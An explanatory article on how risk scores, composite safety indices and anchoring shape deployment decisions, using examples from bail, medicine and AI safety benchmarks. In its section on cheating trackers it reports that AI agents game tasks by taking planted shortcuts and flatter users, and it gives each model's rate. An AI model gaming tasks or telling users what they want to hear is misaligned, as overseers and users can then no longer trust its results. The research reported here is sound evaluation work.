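# How summary risk scores and safety ratings influence deployment decisions

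## What is a summary risk score, and how can it change a decision?

A summary risk score is one number that combines several measurements of risk or safety. Courts, hospitals, schools, lenders and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use such scores, or grades and levels based on them, when deciding whether to let something go ahead.

A summary risk score condenses a lot of evidence into a single mark that someone, often not the person who assigned it, has to act on. A judge setting bail may see that the arrested person scored 4 on a six-point risk scale. A pension fund choosing between two bonds looks at the letter grade a rating agency has given each one. An AI developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities before release, assigns it a risk level and picks the safeguards that go with that level.

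A *rating* is a summary judgement in the form of a grade, star count or letter, usually from an outside body. A *band* is a named range of scores. For example, The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes how the state's early warning system for school dropout labels students low, moderate or high risk. A *threshold* is the value at which a rule or recommendation changes. A *deployment decision* is a choice to put a system, product or measure into use, restrict it or withhold it. Bail decisions are similar, although a judge releases a person rather than a product, and researchers have studied them far more closely.

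The bail tool also clearly separates measuring risk from recommending a decision. APPR, which publishes the tool's rules, says in *How the PSA Works* that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors to produce three scores: for missing a court date, for a new arrest and for a new violent arrest. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids combining the three scores. Each jurisdiction then uses its own table or formula to convert them into a recommendation about release, taking into account local resources and tolerance for misbehaviour. Two counties can therefore make different recommendations from identical scores.

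### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely a score's stated probabilities match how often the event happens. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks cases that end in harm above cases that do not. A score can do well on one and poorly on the other.

Suppose a score gives 100 cases a 10% chance of harm and another 100 a 30% chance, and 10 of the first group and 30 of the second end in harm. The score is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but its discrimination is middling. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC here is about 0.66.

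Doubling every probability, to 20% for one group and 60% for the other, leaves the ranking and the AUC of 0.66 unchanged but makes the probabilities badly wrong. An agency that acts on any case above 15% would then act on all 200 cases instead of 100. Giving every case a probability of 20% would be right on average, since 40 of the 200 end in harm, but useless for telling cases apart.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which earlier researchers had checked on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The scores had almost the same discrimination, or ability to rank patients by risk, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776 respectively. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, and at the traditional 20% threshold it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention,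 nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2 would select. According to the paper, researchers assess calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, far less often than discrimination.

### Why a probability does not settle the decision

Suppose the calibration is good and the probability of harm, if nobody intervenes, is p. The decision maker can go wrong in two ways. Restricting something harmless has a cost, C_FP (FP for false positive). Failing to prevent a harm has a cost too, C_FN (FN for false negative). On average, then, restricting costs (1 − p) × C_FP and not restricting costs p × C_FN. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

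p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the same derivation for software that sorts cases into two classes.

The same evidence, and the same 5% risk of harm, can lead to different decisions depending on the losses assigned to each mistake. If a needless restriction is a loss of 1 and an unprevented harm is a loss of 99, the threshold for restricting is 1 / 100, or 1%. The 5% risk is well above that, so restriction is justified: doing nothing has an expected loss of 4.95, and restricting has one of 0.95. If the losses are 1 and 4, the threshold is 1 / 5, or 20%. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0.20, while restricting still has one of 0.95, so the decision maker should not restrict.

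This is why it can make sense to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The formula can also be used to work out how someone weighs the two errors from the risk at which they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below it, implicitly judges a missed cancer to be four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another man, or his doctor, may choose a different ratio, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the ratio typically subjective. Any institution that prints a recommendation next to a score has chosen a ratio, even if it never wrote it down.

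The formula depends on two conditions that real scores often fail to meet. The first is that p must be a probability. A rating such as "level 4 of 6" is not a probability, and it can't be compared with the threshold until someone works out how often harm follows a level 4. Ling and Sheng describe an alternative, which is to try different cut-offs on past cases and keep the one that gives the smallest total loss. This works if the score ranks cases well, even if it isn't a probability, but it requires many past cases with known outcomes, and there may be none for rare or novel harms.

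The formula also assumes that restriction works. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, object to risk scores in general mainly because a score predicts what happens without an intervention, but people read a high value as advice to intervene. They sort defendants into four groups. Some would not be rearrested with or without cash bail. Some would be rearrested only if released without it, so bail prevents a crime. Some would be rearrested either way. Others would be rearrested only if bail were imposed. A score for risk on release ranks both the second and third groups at the top, though bail helps only with the second.

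The correction to the threshold can be large. If restriction averts only a tenth of the harm in the earlier example, with losses of 1 and 99, restricting a harmful case gains 9.9 instead of 99. The threshold then rises from 1% to about 9%, so a 5% risk no longer justifies restriction.

### How a score gets into a decision

The most obvious way a score can change a decision is by changing the decision maker's estimate of the risk. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) measured this effect with 554 online participants, none of them recruited as judges, who estimated how likely defendants were to break the terms of pretrial release. Some saw a risk score and some did not. The study divided the difference between the two groups' average estimates by the difference between the score and the average estimate of those who had not seen it. Zero means the score made no difference, and one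 means people adopted it. The average was 0.61, so if people would have guessed 30% unaided and the score was 50%, the typical estimate would be about 42%. Whether so strong an influence is a reasonable use of evidence or *anchoring*, the tendency to be drawn towards any number seen first, is a separate question. A revised estimate need not change the decision. Someone who imposes restrictions when the risk exceeds 20% would impose them at both 30% and 42%.

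A score can also trigger a rule, which can change a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. Hospitals calculate early warning scores from vital signs and send an alert when a score crosses a threshold. Financial rules have similarly tied consequences to bond ratings, and AI developers' policies tie safeguards to risk levels. Under such rules, a small error near the threshold can change the decision, while a large error far from it may not.

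A risk score can also affect which students get attention first. A school with a list of high-risk students knows whom to call first, and the students further down the list wait. The Markup, citing a forthcoming academic study, warned that the Wisconsin system could lead to students of colour being "systemically overlooked and de-prioritized" if schools used it this way.

The last route is blame. A decision that departs from what the score or its attached recommendation implies is called an *override*. An official whose override turns out to be wrong will have to explain it, while an official who went along with the score has an excuse. Green and Chen cite earlier work on automation for the claim that such tools can create a "moral buffer" between people and the effects of their decisions. This is plausible, but their own experiment did not test it. Blame is probably the hardest of the routes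 to observe, since few people will report that they followed a score to protect themselves.

### Accuracy and influence come apart

An accurate score may therefore change nothing. It may match what people already believed, or shift their estimate too little to cross the threshold at which they would decide differently. They may also not look at it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

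People may also look at a score and act on it, but have no effective action available. According to the same review, an observational study of the Wisconsin dropout score suggested weak or no effects on student success. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025), which reports the study, also questions how much individual predictions add where inequality drives the outcome. It says this argument holds even if the predictions are highly accurate and effective interventions exist. The finding about graduation doesn't show whether teachers acted differently, because a score can change many decisions without changing the outcome.

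A score that predicts poorly may still have a large effect if a rule or an alarm depends on it. Liu and colleagues report that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers checked it, yet produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Each alert takes up staff time, and staff who see too many may stop responding to the correct ones.

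### How researchers measure the effect

Checking a score against outcomes cannot show whether it influenced anyone. To measure its influence, researchers need to know what the same decision makers would have done without the score.

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure how showing a score changes decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the PSA was available for bail hearings but the judge saw it only in a random selection of them. Because the selection was random, any difference in the judge's decisions larger than chance would produce is the effect of showing the score. The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change.

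That second result is hard to measure because of what statisticians call the selective labels problem. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done if released without it. Randomly choosing which cases come with a score still allows a comparison. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without. Without it, the judge releases 480 people who stay out of trouble and 120 who do not; with it, 530 and 120. Nobody knows how many of each thousand would have stayed out of trouble if released, but random assignment makes that number the same in both groups, apart from chance variation. The judge therefore imposes bail needlessly on about 50 fewer people with the score, although the total number of errors remains unknown.

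A trial measures the effect of what the researchers randomised. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a child-protection experiment in which researchers encouraged workers to check an algorithm's score but did not require it. Comparing cases with and without the tool therefore measures the effect of having it available, not of reading the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a trial in selective college admissions that randomised which of several models' scores a reviewer saw. The models often disagreed about the same applicant, but the choice of model barely affected reviewers' decisions. The trial does not show what reviewers would have decided without a score.

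Another difficulty with human subjects is that a judge who sees the score in half of her cases may let it influence her decisions in the other half, which would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate several judges and calculate how much an experiment's design can change its estimate.

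When a trial is impossible, researchers can sometimes use *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold or of a policy's starting date. If a hospital's alert goes out at a score of 7, patients just below and just above that score should be about equally ill, so a sudden jump in treatment or survival there is the effect of the alert. But a hospital scores the same patient many times, and the analyst has to choose one score per patient, a complication that *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines. The highest score of the stay is a natural choice because it shows whether the patient ever crossed the threshold. However, an early alert may lead to treatment that keeps later scores down, in which case the alert has changed the score the analyst is using to sort the patients.

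The method covers less than a trial does. It estimates the effect only for cases near the line, and a patient far above it might respond quite differently. It also captures only the effect of crossing the line. Two patients just on either side have nearly the same score, which tells a doctor nearly the same thing about each, so any influence the score has on doctors' beliefs across its whole range will not show up as a jump at the line.

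## How is one number made from many measurements?

The builder of a summary score must choose which indicators to include, put them on a common scale, weight them and combine them. If the result is a grade, the builder must also divide the scale into bands. Statisticians call the combined score a *composite index*. Some builders leave the measurements separate, and APPR's rules forbid combining the three bail scores. Most do combine them, and two builders who make different choices can produce opposite rankings from the same measurements.

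### From indicators to a grade

A summary score can lose information before any averaging is done. Many AI safety tests record only whether a model passed or failed, or whether it refused or answered. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, objects that a refusal may come from a safe model, an over-cautious one or one that misunderstood the instruction. Averaging cannot separate these cases later. Grading can also lose information. In Reynolds's small pilot, with 18 test items and 54 model answers, a language model acting as judge matched Reynolds's labels between 67% and 98% of the time, depending on the kind of label. On the answers Reynolds had marked as risky, it never matched exactly. Because risky answers were rare, the judge could miss them all and still have high average agreement.

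Next, the indicators need a common scale. A percentage of refused requests can't be added to the number of hours an attacker needs to break in. One usual method gives the worst system in the comparison 0 and the best 100, and spaces the others in between:

normalised value = 100 × (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

Suppose a scale gives the worst system 0 and the best 100. If the systems hold out against attackers for between 2 and 10 hours, one that lasts 6 hours scores 50. If a new system then lasts 42 hours, the 6-hour system's score drops to 10, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Fixed end points avoid this, but someone has to choose them.

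Two imaginary systems show how weighting and combining results can affect an overall score. Each system is scored on three kinds of harm, with 100 as the safest possible score. System A scores 95, 95 and 20. System B scores 70 on all three.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| Mean with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 | 80 | 70 | A |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | about 56.5 | 70 | B |
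| Worst result only | 20 | 70 | B |

If the third harm has weight v and the other two share the rest, A's weighted mean is 95(1 − v) + 20v, or 95 − 75v, which is above 70 whenever v is below one third. A builder will therefore rank A first if they consider the third harm slightly less important than the others, and B first if they consider it slightly more important.

The rules differ in how much a good result can make up for a bad one. In the equal-weight mean, a point counts the same on every harm, so A's two 95s fully offset its 20. In a geometric mean, equal percentage changes count equally, so raising A's 20 by one point, or 5%, helps as much as raising one of its 95s by almost five points. The worst-result rule allows no compensation, so A's score would stay at 20 even if it reached 100 on the first two harms.

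An average makes sense when the harms add up and the buyer cares about the total. It makes less sense when the system scores low on resisting requests for help with a biological weapon, because a high score on bias doesn't make up for that. Using the worst result as the overall score avoids this problem, but then any error in that one measurement is also an error in the overall score.

Grouping scores into bands discards more information. EuroSafeAI, a research group that tests AI models, has an index on its *Research Output* page that gives an A for 80 points or more, a B for 65 to 79, a C for 50 to 64 and a D below 50. A model scoring 79 gets the same grade as one scoring 65, but a lower grade than one scoring 80. The group's newer dashboard has fifteen bands, from F− to A+. The two products measure different things, but a score of 48 would be a D under the index's cut points and a C under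 the dashboard's.

### When the inputs are only ranks

Multiplying or averaging is valid only when the inputs are quantities, but often they are only ranks. Engineers looking for ways a product could fail commonly rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ranks into a *risk priority number* and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first. But the ranks give only an order, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad.

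Two failures might be equally hard to detect, each with a detection rank of 5. The first has severity 8 and frequency 2, so multiplying its three ranks gives 80. The second has severity 5 and frequency 3, which gives 75. Severity 8 might stand for a loss of £2 million and severity 5 for £500,000, while frequency 2 means once in 10,000 uses and frequency 3 once in 1,000. The expected loss per use would then be £200 for the first failure and £500 for the second, but the engineers would start with the first because its number is higher. Multiplying can also give very different failures the same number, since the 1,000 possible combinations of ranks yield only 120 different products.

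A risk matrix is a table with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a label such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such a table can give the higher label to the smaller risk. For example, a matrix might divide likelihood at 50% and severity at 50 on a scale of 100, and rate a hazard low if it falls in the lower half on both, medium if it falls in the upper half on one, and high if it falls in the upper half on both. A hazard with a 60% likelihood and a severity of 15 would then be rated medium, while one with a 40% likelihood and a severity of 35 would be rated low, even though its expected loss is larger (14 rather than 9).

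A risk matrix can rank a whole class of hazards wrongly. Among hazards whose likelihood (in per cent) and severity add up to 75, every hazard rated medium has a smaller expected loss (below 12.5) than every hazard rated low (at least 12.5). Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger risk from a medium and a low hazard in this group would always choose wrongly, so tossing a coin would do better. Cox's warning applies most to fields where the common hazards are mild and the rare ones severe, which describes many fields fairly well.

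AI evaluators also average ranks. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) have a judge model rate each test conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, then average the ratings and rescale the result to 0 to 100. Suppose one model gets nine 4s and one 0, while another gets six 4s and four 3s. Both score 90, but only the first has failed severely. Gautam and colleagues therefore report the share of most severe failures next to the average. When they compared two models for the Norwegian public sector, Borealis and Gemma 3, the safer choice depended on the kind of scenario and on which risk measure the buyer used.

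### Why raters disagree

Investors ran into this problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, where one agency can rate a company highly and another rate it poorly. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies and split their disagreements into differences of scope, measurement and weight. Scope is what an agency counts, so one may include lobbying and another leave it out. Measurement is how an agency assesses what it counts. For example, one might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Measurement accounted for the largest part of the disagreement and weights for the smallest. People usually argue about the weights in a composite index, so they may overlook the larger sources of disagreement.

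Two recent trackers use different measurements to estimate how often AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, get a good result by cheating instead of doing the work. One is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the security company Gray Swan. The tracker's figures appear in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, which comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Three models appear under the same name in both sets of figures.

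| Model | Gray Swan's tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Both tests put Claude Opus 5.5 far ahead of the other two models but rank those two in opposite orders. Neither order is the true one, because the tests use different tasks. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios. CheatBench has 13 task environments and two sets of chat questions, and most of the environments combine a hard task with a planted shortcut. In one, an agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while a file with the coordinates is in another folder. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing that it exists doesn't.

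Small details of a test's set-up can greatly affect the result. Phan and colleagues reran another researcher's chess task with one sentence of the prompt changed, so that it asked the agent to show its chess ability with other players instead of beating the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply. Comparisons across trackers are even less reliable when the trackers test different versions of a model. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's tests and GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 47% on CheatBench, but nobody can tell from those two figures how much of the gap comes from the newer model and how much from the test.

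CheatBench's overall figure is a composite index, the plain average of ten categories. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have similar overall figures, 46% and 47%, but their results differ widely by category. Fable cheated 90% of the time in a drawing competition, where Astra never cheated, and 43% of the time on routine calculations, where Astra always did. A company that wants an agent for office work and software, and averages only those two categories, would get 55% for Fable and 27.5% for Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 has a low overall figure but cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks.

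Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is one of the ten categories in the average, but its score isn't a cheating rate. Phan and colleagues measure how far a model's estimate of a probability moves towards the user's opinion, as a share of the distance it could have moved. If the estimate rises from 60% to 64% for a user who thinks the event likely, it has moved 4 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the model scores 10. The average counts that 10 the same as cheating in 10% of tasks.

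IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, an article for people who buy and run business software, calls each model's overall figure its "cheat probability" and presents Claude Opus 5.5 as the most trustworthy. The figures are averages over tasks designed to tempt an agent, so a score of 11% doesn't mean an 11% chance that the agent will cheat on a customer's invoices. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

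### Inside the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

In December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a composite safety index. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The company developed AA-Safety-Adversarial to test whether a model still refuses when users try common tricks for getting round its safeguards. The other four draw on public tests. One of these tests, FORTRESS, pairs every malicious prompt with a harmless one, according to its publisher, Scale Labs.

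Artificial Analysis combines the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses with the percentage of harmless ones that it answers, using a mean that gives refusals more weight. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would get the top score. How much such a model loses under the combined score depends on the weight and the kind of mean. If refusals had two thirds of the weight, for example, an arithmetic mean would give it about 67 out of 100, and a geometric mean would give it 0.

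The first version of the index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse material, help with weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It has listed deception and malicious use of tools as later additions. This is a defensible way to begin, but Artificial Analysis introduces the index with a different worry, that models pursue their goals persistently and with harmful side effects. A model that refuses every harmful request could still do this, for example by cheating on the tasks it accepts.

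Outside companies helped draw those boundaries. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the two firms developed the list of risks behind the index. NVIDIA also releases its own models, so it has helped define the harms by which buyers may judge its products.

Artificial Analysis also tests open and proprietary models under different conditions. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers run there. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety filters, to imitate a determined wrongdoer who would leave them off. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, gives another reason to consider how a model behaves without filters. In remarks that iAfrica relays from TechCrunch, he says a firm that hosts an open model itself wants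 reasonable behaviour built in. But part of the gap between an open and a proprietary model on this index may come from the filters, so a firm that plans to add good filters of its own will learn little from that gap about its finished product.

### A grade that moves with a slider

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) leaves some of these choices to the reader. The dashboard, published in September 2026, is EuroSafeAI's work and has no official status, but it takes its four categories from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. To score models in these categories, the researchers ran 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

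A slider lets the reader decide how much a model's general ability should count against it:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a separate index of capability from Artificial Analysis, and w is the position of the slider, from 0 to 1. The formula is a weighted geometric mean of safety and lack of ability. Consider two hypothetical models. X behaves better and is far more capable, with s = 75 and c = 50. Y has s = 65 and c = 15. The dashboard's bands would grade them like this:

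| Slider position | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 75, B+ | 65, B− |
| w = 0.5 | about 61, B− | about 74, B+ |
| w = 1 | 50, C | 85, A− |

The two models swap ranks when the slider passes about 0.21, though neither model has changed. Including ability makes sense because a model that complies with requests to help with an attack is more dangerous if it is more capable. At the far end of the slider, however, the grade no longer depends on behaviour, so a weak model with no safeguards gets an excellent grade. The problem with ranks also applies here. A geometric mean needs quantities with a true zero, but a point on the capability index depends on which tests its makers included, so a new edition of the index could change a model's safety grade.

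The same dashboard has a switch between average and worst-case results. The researchers gave each item to a model in several reworded forms and in a simulated work setting. The average view uses all the answers, while the worst-case view averages only the lowest score from each item. If a model gives a safe answer to four out of five versions of an item and a fully unsafe answer to the fifth, it gets 80 for that item in the average view and 0 in the worst-case view.

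Scores fell by 14 to 37 points under worst-case scoring. Some drop is expected, because the lowest of several scores can't exceed their average, and random variation in the answers makes the drop larger. Some may also come from the rewording itself, since a human checker judged that only 83% of a sample of rewritten items preserved the original harm. Even so, a drop of 37 points shows that a respectable average can include many requests that a model refuses in one wording and grants in another.

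Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, though people who misjudge their own understanding probably overstate it.

This dashboard also differs from other graders in scope. It gives Anthropic's models a B+, whereas the Future of Life Institute, which grades company practices, gave the company a C+, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*.

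### How reliable is a composite of safety tests?

The choice among safety tests would matter little if they all measured one underlying quality. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined how far they do by testing six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests. The models answered both directly and inside three kinds of *scaffold*, software that organises a model's work by splitting up tasks, supplying tools or adding a second check. The main analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

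A separate experiment with 4,400 answers compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of them. Measured safety was higher in the open-ended form, by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. An answer key marked the multiple-choice answers and a model judge marked the others, so the gaps reflect the whole testing procedure and don't show that the models became safer. The format could still change a deployment decision. On sycophancy, the same models scored 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form, so they would fail a 50% threshold in the first and pass it in the second.

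Averaging also hid large changes in opposite directions. One scaffold breaks a question into parts, has the model work on each part separately and then assembles an answer. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. The pooled change across the models was 0.4 points.

Gringras then estimated the reliability of a composite with a *generalizability coefficient*, G. Such a coefficient is the share of the variation in averaged scores that comes from lasting differences between the things measured, rather than from the particular tests and conditions. It ranges from 0, where the models' order is due to chance in the choice of tests, to 1, where a new set of similar tests would rank them in the same order. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

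The study leaves open whether composites work, because the interval around 0.251 runs from a composite that is useless for telling models apart to one that is very good at it. The 60,112 answers help less than they appear to, probably because the question concerns models and benchmarks, and the study had only six models and four benchmarks. G also depends on which models are compared. If all six were about equally safe, G would be low even with perfect measurements, because there would be few real differences between them. A G near 1 would show that the ranking is repeatable, but not that higher-ranked models do less harm in use.

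Gringras concludes that a single composite isn't a defensible basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. That follows if whoever relies on the score has to show that it is reliable, which seems right when a mistake could be serious, but it is less clear for a buyer who would otherwise have to guess. The stronger evidence against this composite is that the models ranked differently on different benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark explained 1.9% of the variation in the answers, more than the 1.5% explained by the choice of model alone.

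### The case for one number

Artificial Analysis lists 56 models on its safety chart, with five evaluations each, so a buyer without a summary would have 280 results to compare. Any buyer who compares them has to weight them somehow, and unwritten weights can change from one model to the next or come to favour the supplier the buyer already prefers. A published formula treats every model alike, and critics can examine and challenge it. The slider on the EuroSafeAI dashboard makes its assumptions more visible than a fixed formula does, but it also lets a salesperson look for the setting that suits the product.

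Makers of composite scores believe that easier comparison is worth the loss of detail. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis calls its nine-part capability index more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric, though it concedes that the index may not suit every use. A maker's opinion of its own product is weak evidence, but people do want such a number, and those with little time will use a single figure if they can find one. For example, CheatBench came with results for ten categories, and IT Brew gave its readers the overall percentages.

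Averaging also has a statistical justification when indicators measure the same thing and their errors are independent, because much of the error cancels. The average of sixteen equally noisy tests has a typical error one quarter that of a single test. Gautam and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated their own test. For safe models, the result of one run typically differed from the result of all ten by 8.3 points, and the result of nine runs together differed by 0.9 points, though partly because those nine were among the ten. The argument is much weaker for indicators that measure different things. Averaging sycophancy with resistance to weapons requests lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on the other.

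A builder can keep the summary score but handle intolerable failures separately from the average. A buyer might reject any system that scores below 40 on any harm, then rank the rest by their mean. System A, which scored 95, 95 and 20, would be rejected before any averaging. Gautam and colleagues report a separate count of severe failures, which makes this kind of rule possible. Gringras would replace the composite with a table of safety rates for buyers, with a row for each kind of harm and a column for each way of running the model.

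## Do people anchor on a score they are shown?

People anchor on a score when they move their estimates further towards it than the information it carries justifies. Psychologists have produced this effect with numbers that carry no information, even among experienced lawyers. Anchoring is harder to test for with risk scores, because they usually carry information and a sensible person should move towards them. In laboratory studies, people often shift their estimates a long way towards a risk score, but the trial in college admissions found little effect on reviewers' decisions.

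### How far should a score move someone?

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% risk of missing court and then sees a score of 50%. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine them is a weighted average in which

weight on the score = V_J / (V_J + V_S).

Here V_J and V_S are the average squared errors of the judge's estimates and of the score. If the two are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5 and the judge should move to 40%. If the judge's typical error is twice the score's, V_J is four times V_S, so the weight is 0.8 and the judge should move to 46%. A judge who moved that far would look heavily anchored but be using the evidence well. The formula fails if the two estimates share mistakes. A judge who has already fully accounted for every fact behind the score shouldn't move at all.

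The average influence of 0.61 that Green and Chen measured is therefore not evidence of bias by itself. Their other results suggest that participants gave the score too little weight. Green and Chen graded each prediction as 1 minus the squared gap between prediction and outcome, so a perfect prediction earned 1. Participants' predictions averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, but the score alone averaged 0.807. The ten participants who said they had followed the score completely averaged 0.81, and the nine who said they had ignored it averaged 0.77, although these groups are tiny and their members chose their own strategies.

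Another of their results is harder to defend as sensible updating. When the score was higher than the average unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it was lower, its influence was about the same for both groups. The score was well calibrated, so its accuracy doesn't obviously justify trusting it more when it raised the estimated risk for a Black defendant. However, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) looked for the same pattern in a similar experiment and did not find it.

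### Numbers that carry no information

The cleanest test of anchoring uses an obviously irrelevant number, because any movement towards it is then a mistake. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65. After seeing the wheel stop, participants estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

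The *anchoring index* expresses this as the difference between the median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55, or about 0.36.

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Some researchers use averages instead of medians.

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested anchoring on legal professionals. In one experiment, participants considered a shoplifting case and threw a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to come up either low or high. Those who threw a low number gave an average sentence of five months, and those who threw a high number gave eight. In other experiments, a sentencing demand affected participants' sentences even when it came from an irrelevant source or they knew it was random. Expertise and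 experience did not reduce the effect.

Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues later pooled experiments on anchoring in legal decisions in a meta-analysis and found an overall effect, which makes a fluke unlikely. The result is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in court, because these experiments typically use invented cases and no real defendant is sentenced.

### Why would an irrelevant number matter?

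Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to *insufficient adjustment*, meaning that people start from the number, move towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. Someone who starts at 65 comes down only to 45, while someone who starts at 10 goes up only to 25. However, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence of such one-way movement.

The main alternative explanation is selective recall. A lawyer who considers whether a high number might be the right sentence thinks of reasons for severity, and she still recalls those reasons easily when she settles on a figure. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this in their fourth experiment and found that incriminating arguments came to mind more readily for participants who had seen a high number than for those who had seen a low one. This is fairly direct support for selective recall in sentencing, though people could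 also adjust too little from the number they saw.

The explanations suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting away from the number too soon, making them think for longer should help. If the number changes which evidence they think of, more thought may only produce more of the same evidence, and forming a view before seeing the number should work better.

### Scores that are wrong

A miscalculated sentencing recommendation is a better comparison for a faulty risk score than a dice throw, because it looks official but is wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied such errors under guidelines that turn the offence and criminal record into a recommended sentence. Suppose two offenders have the same offence and record, but a calculation error gives one of them a higher recommendation. If that offender also tends to get a longer sentence, the judge has responded to the number itself.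 Fogliato and colleagues cite the study among those showing that anchoring affects judicial decisions.

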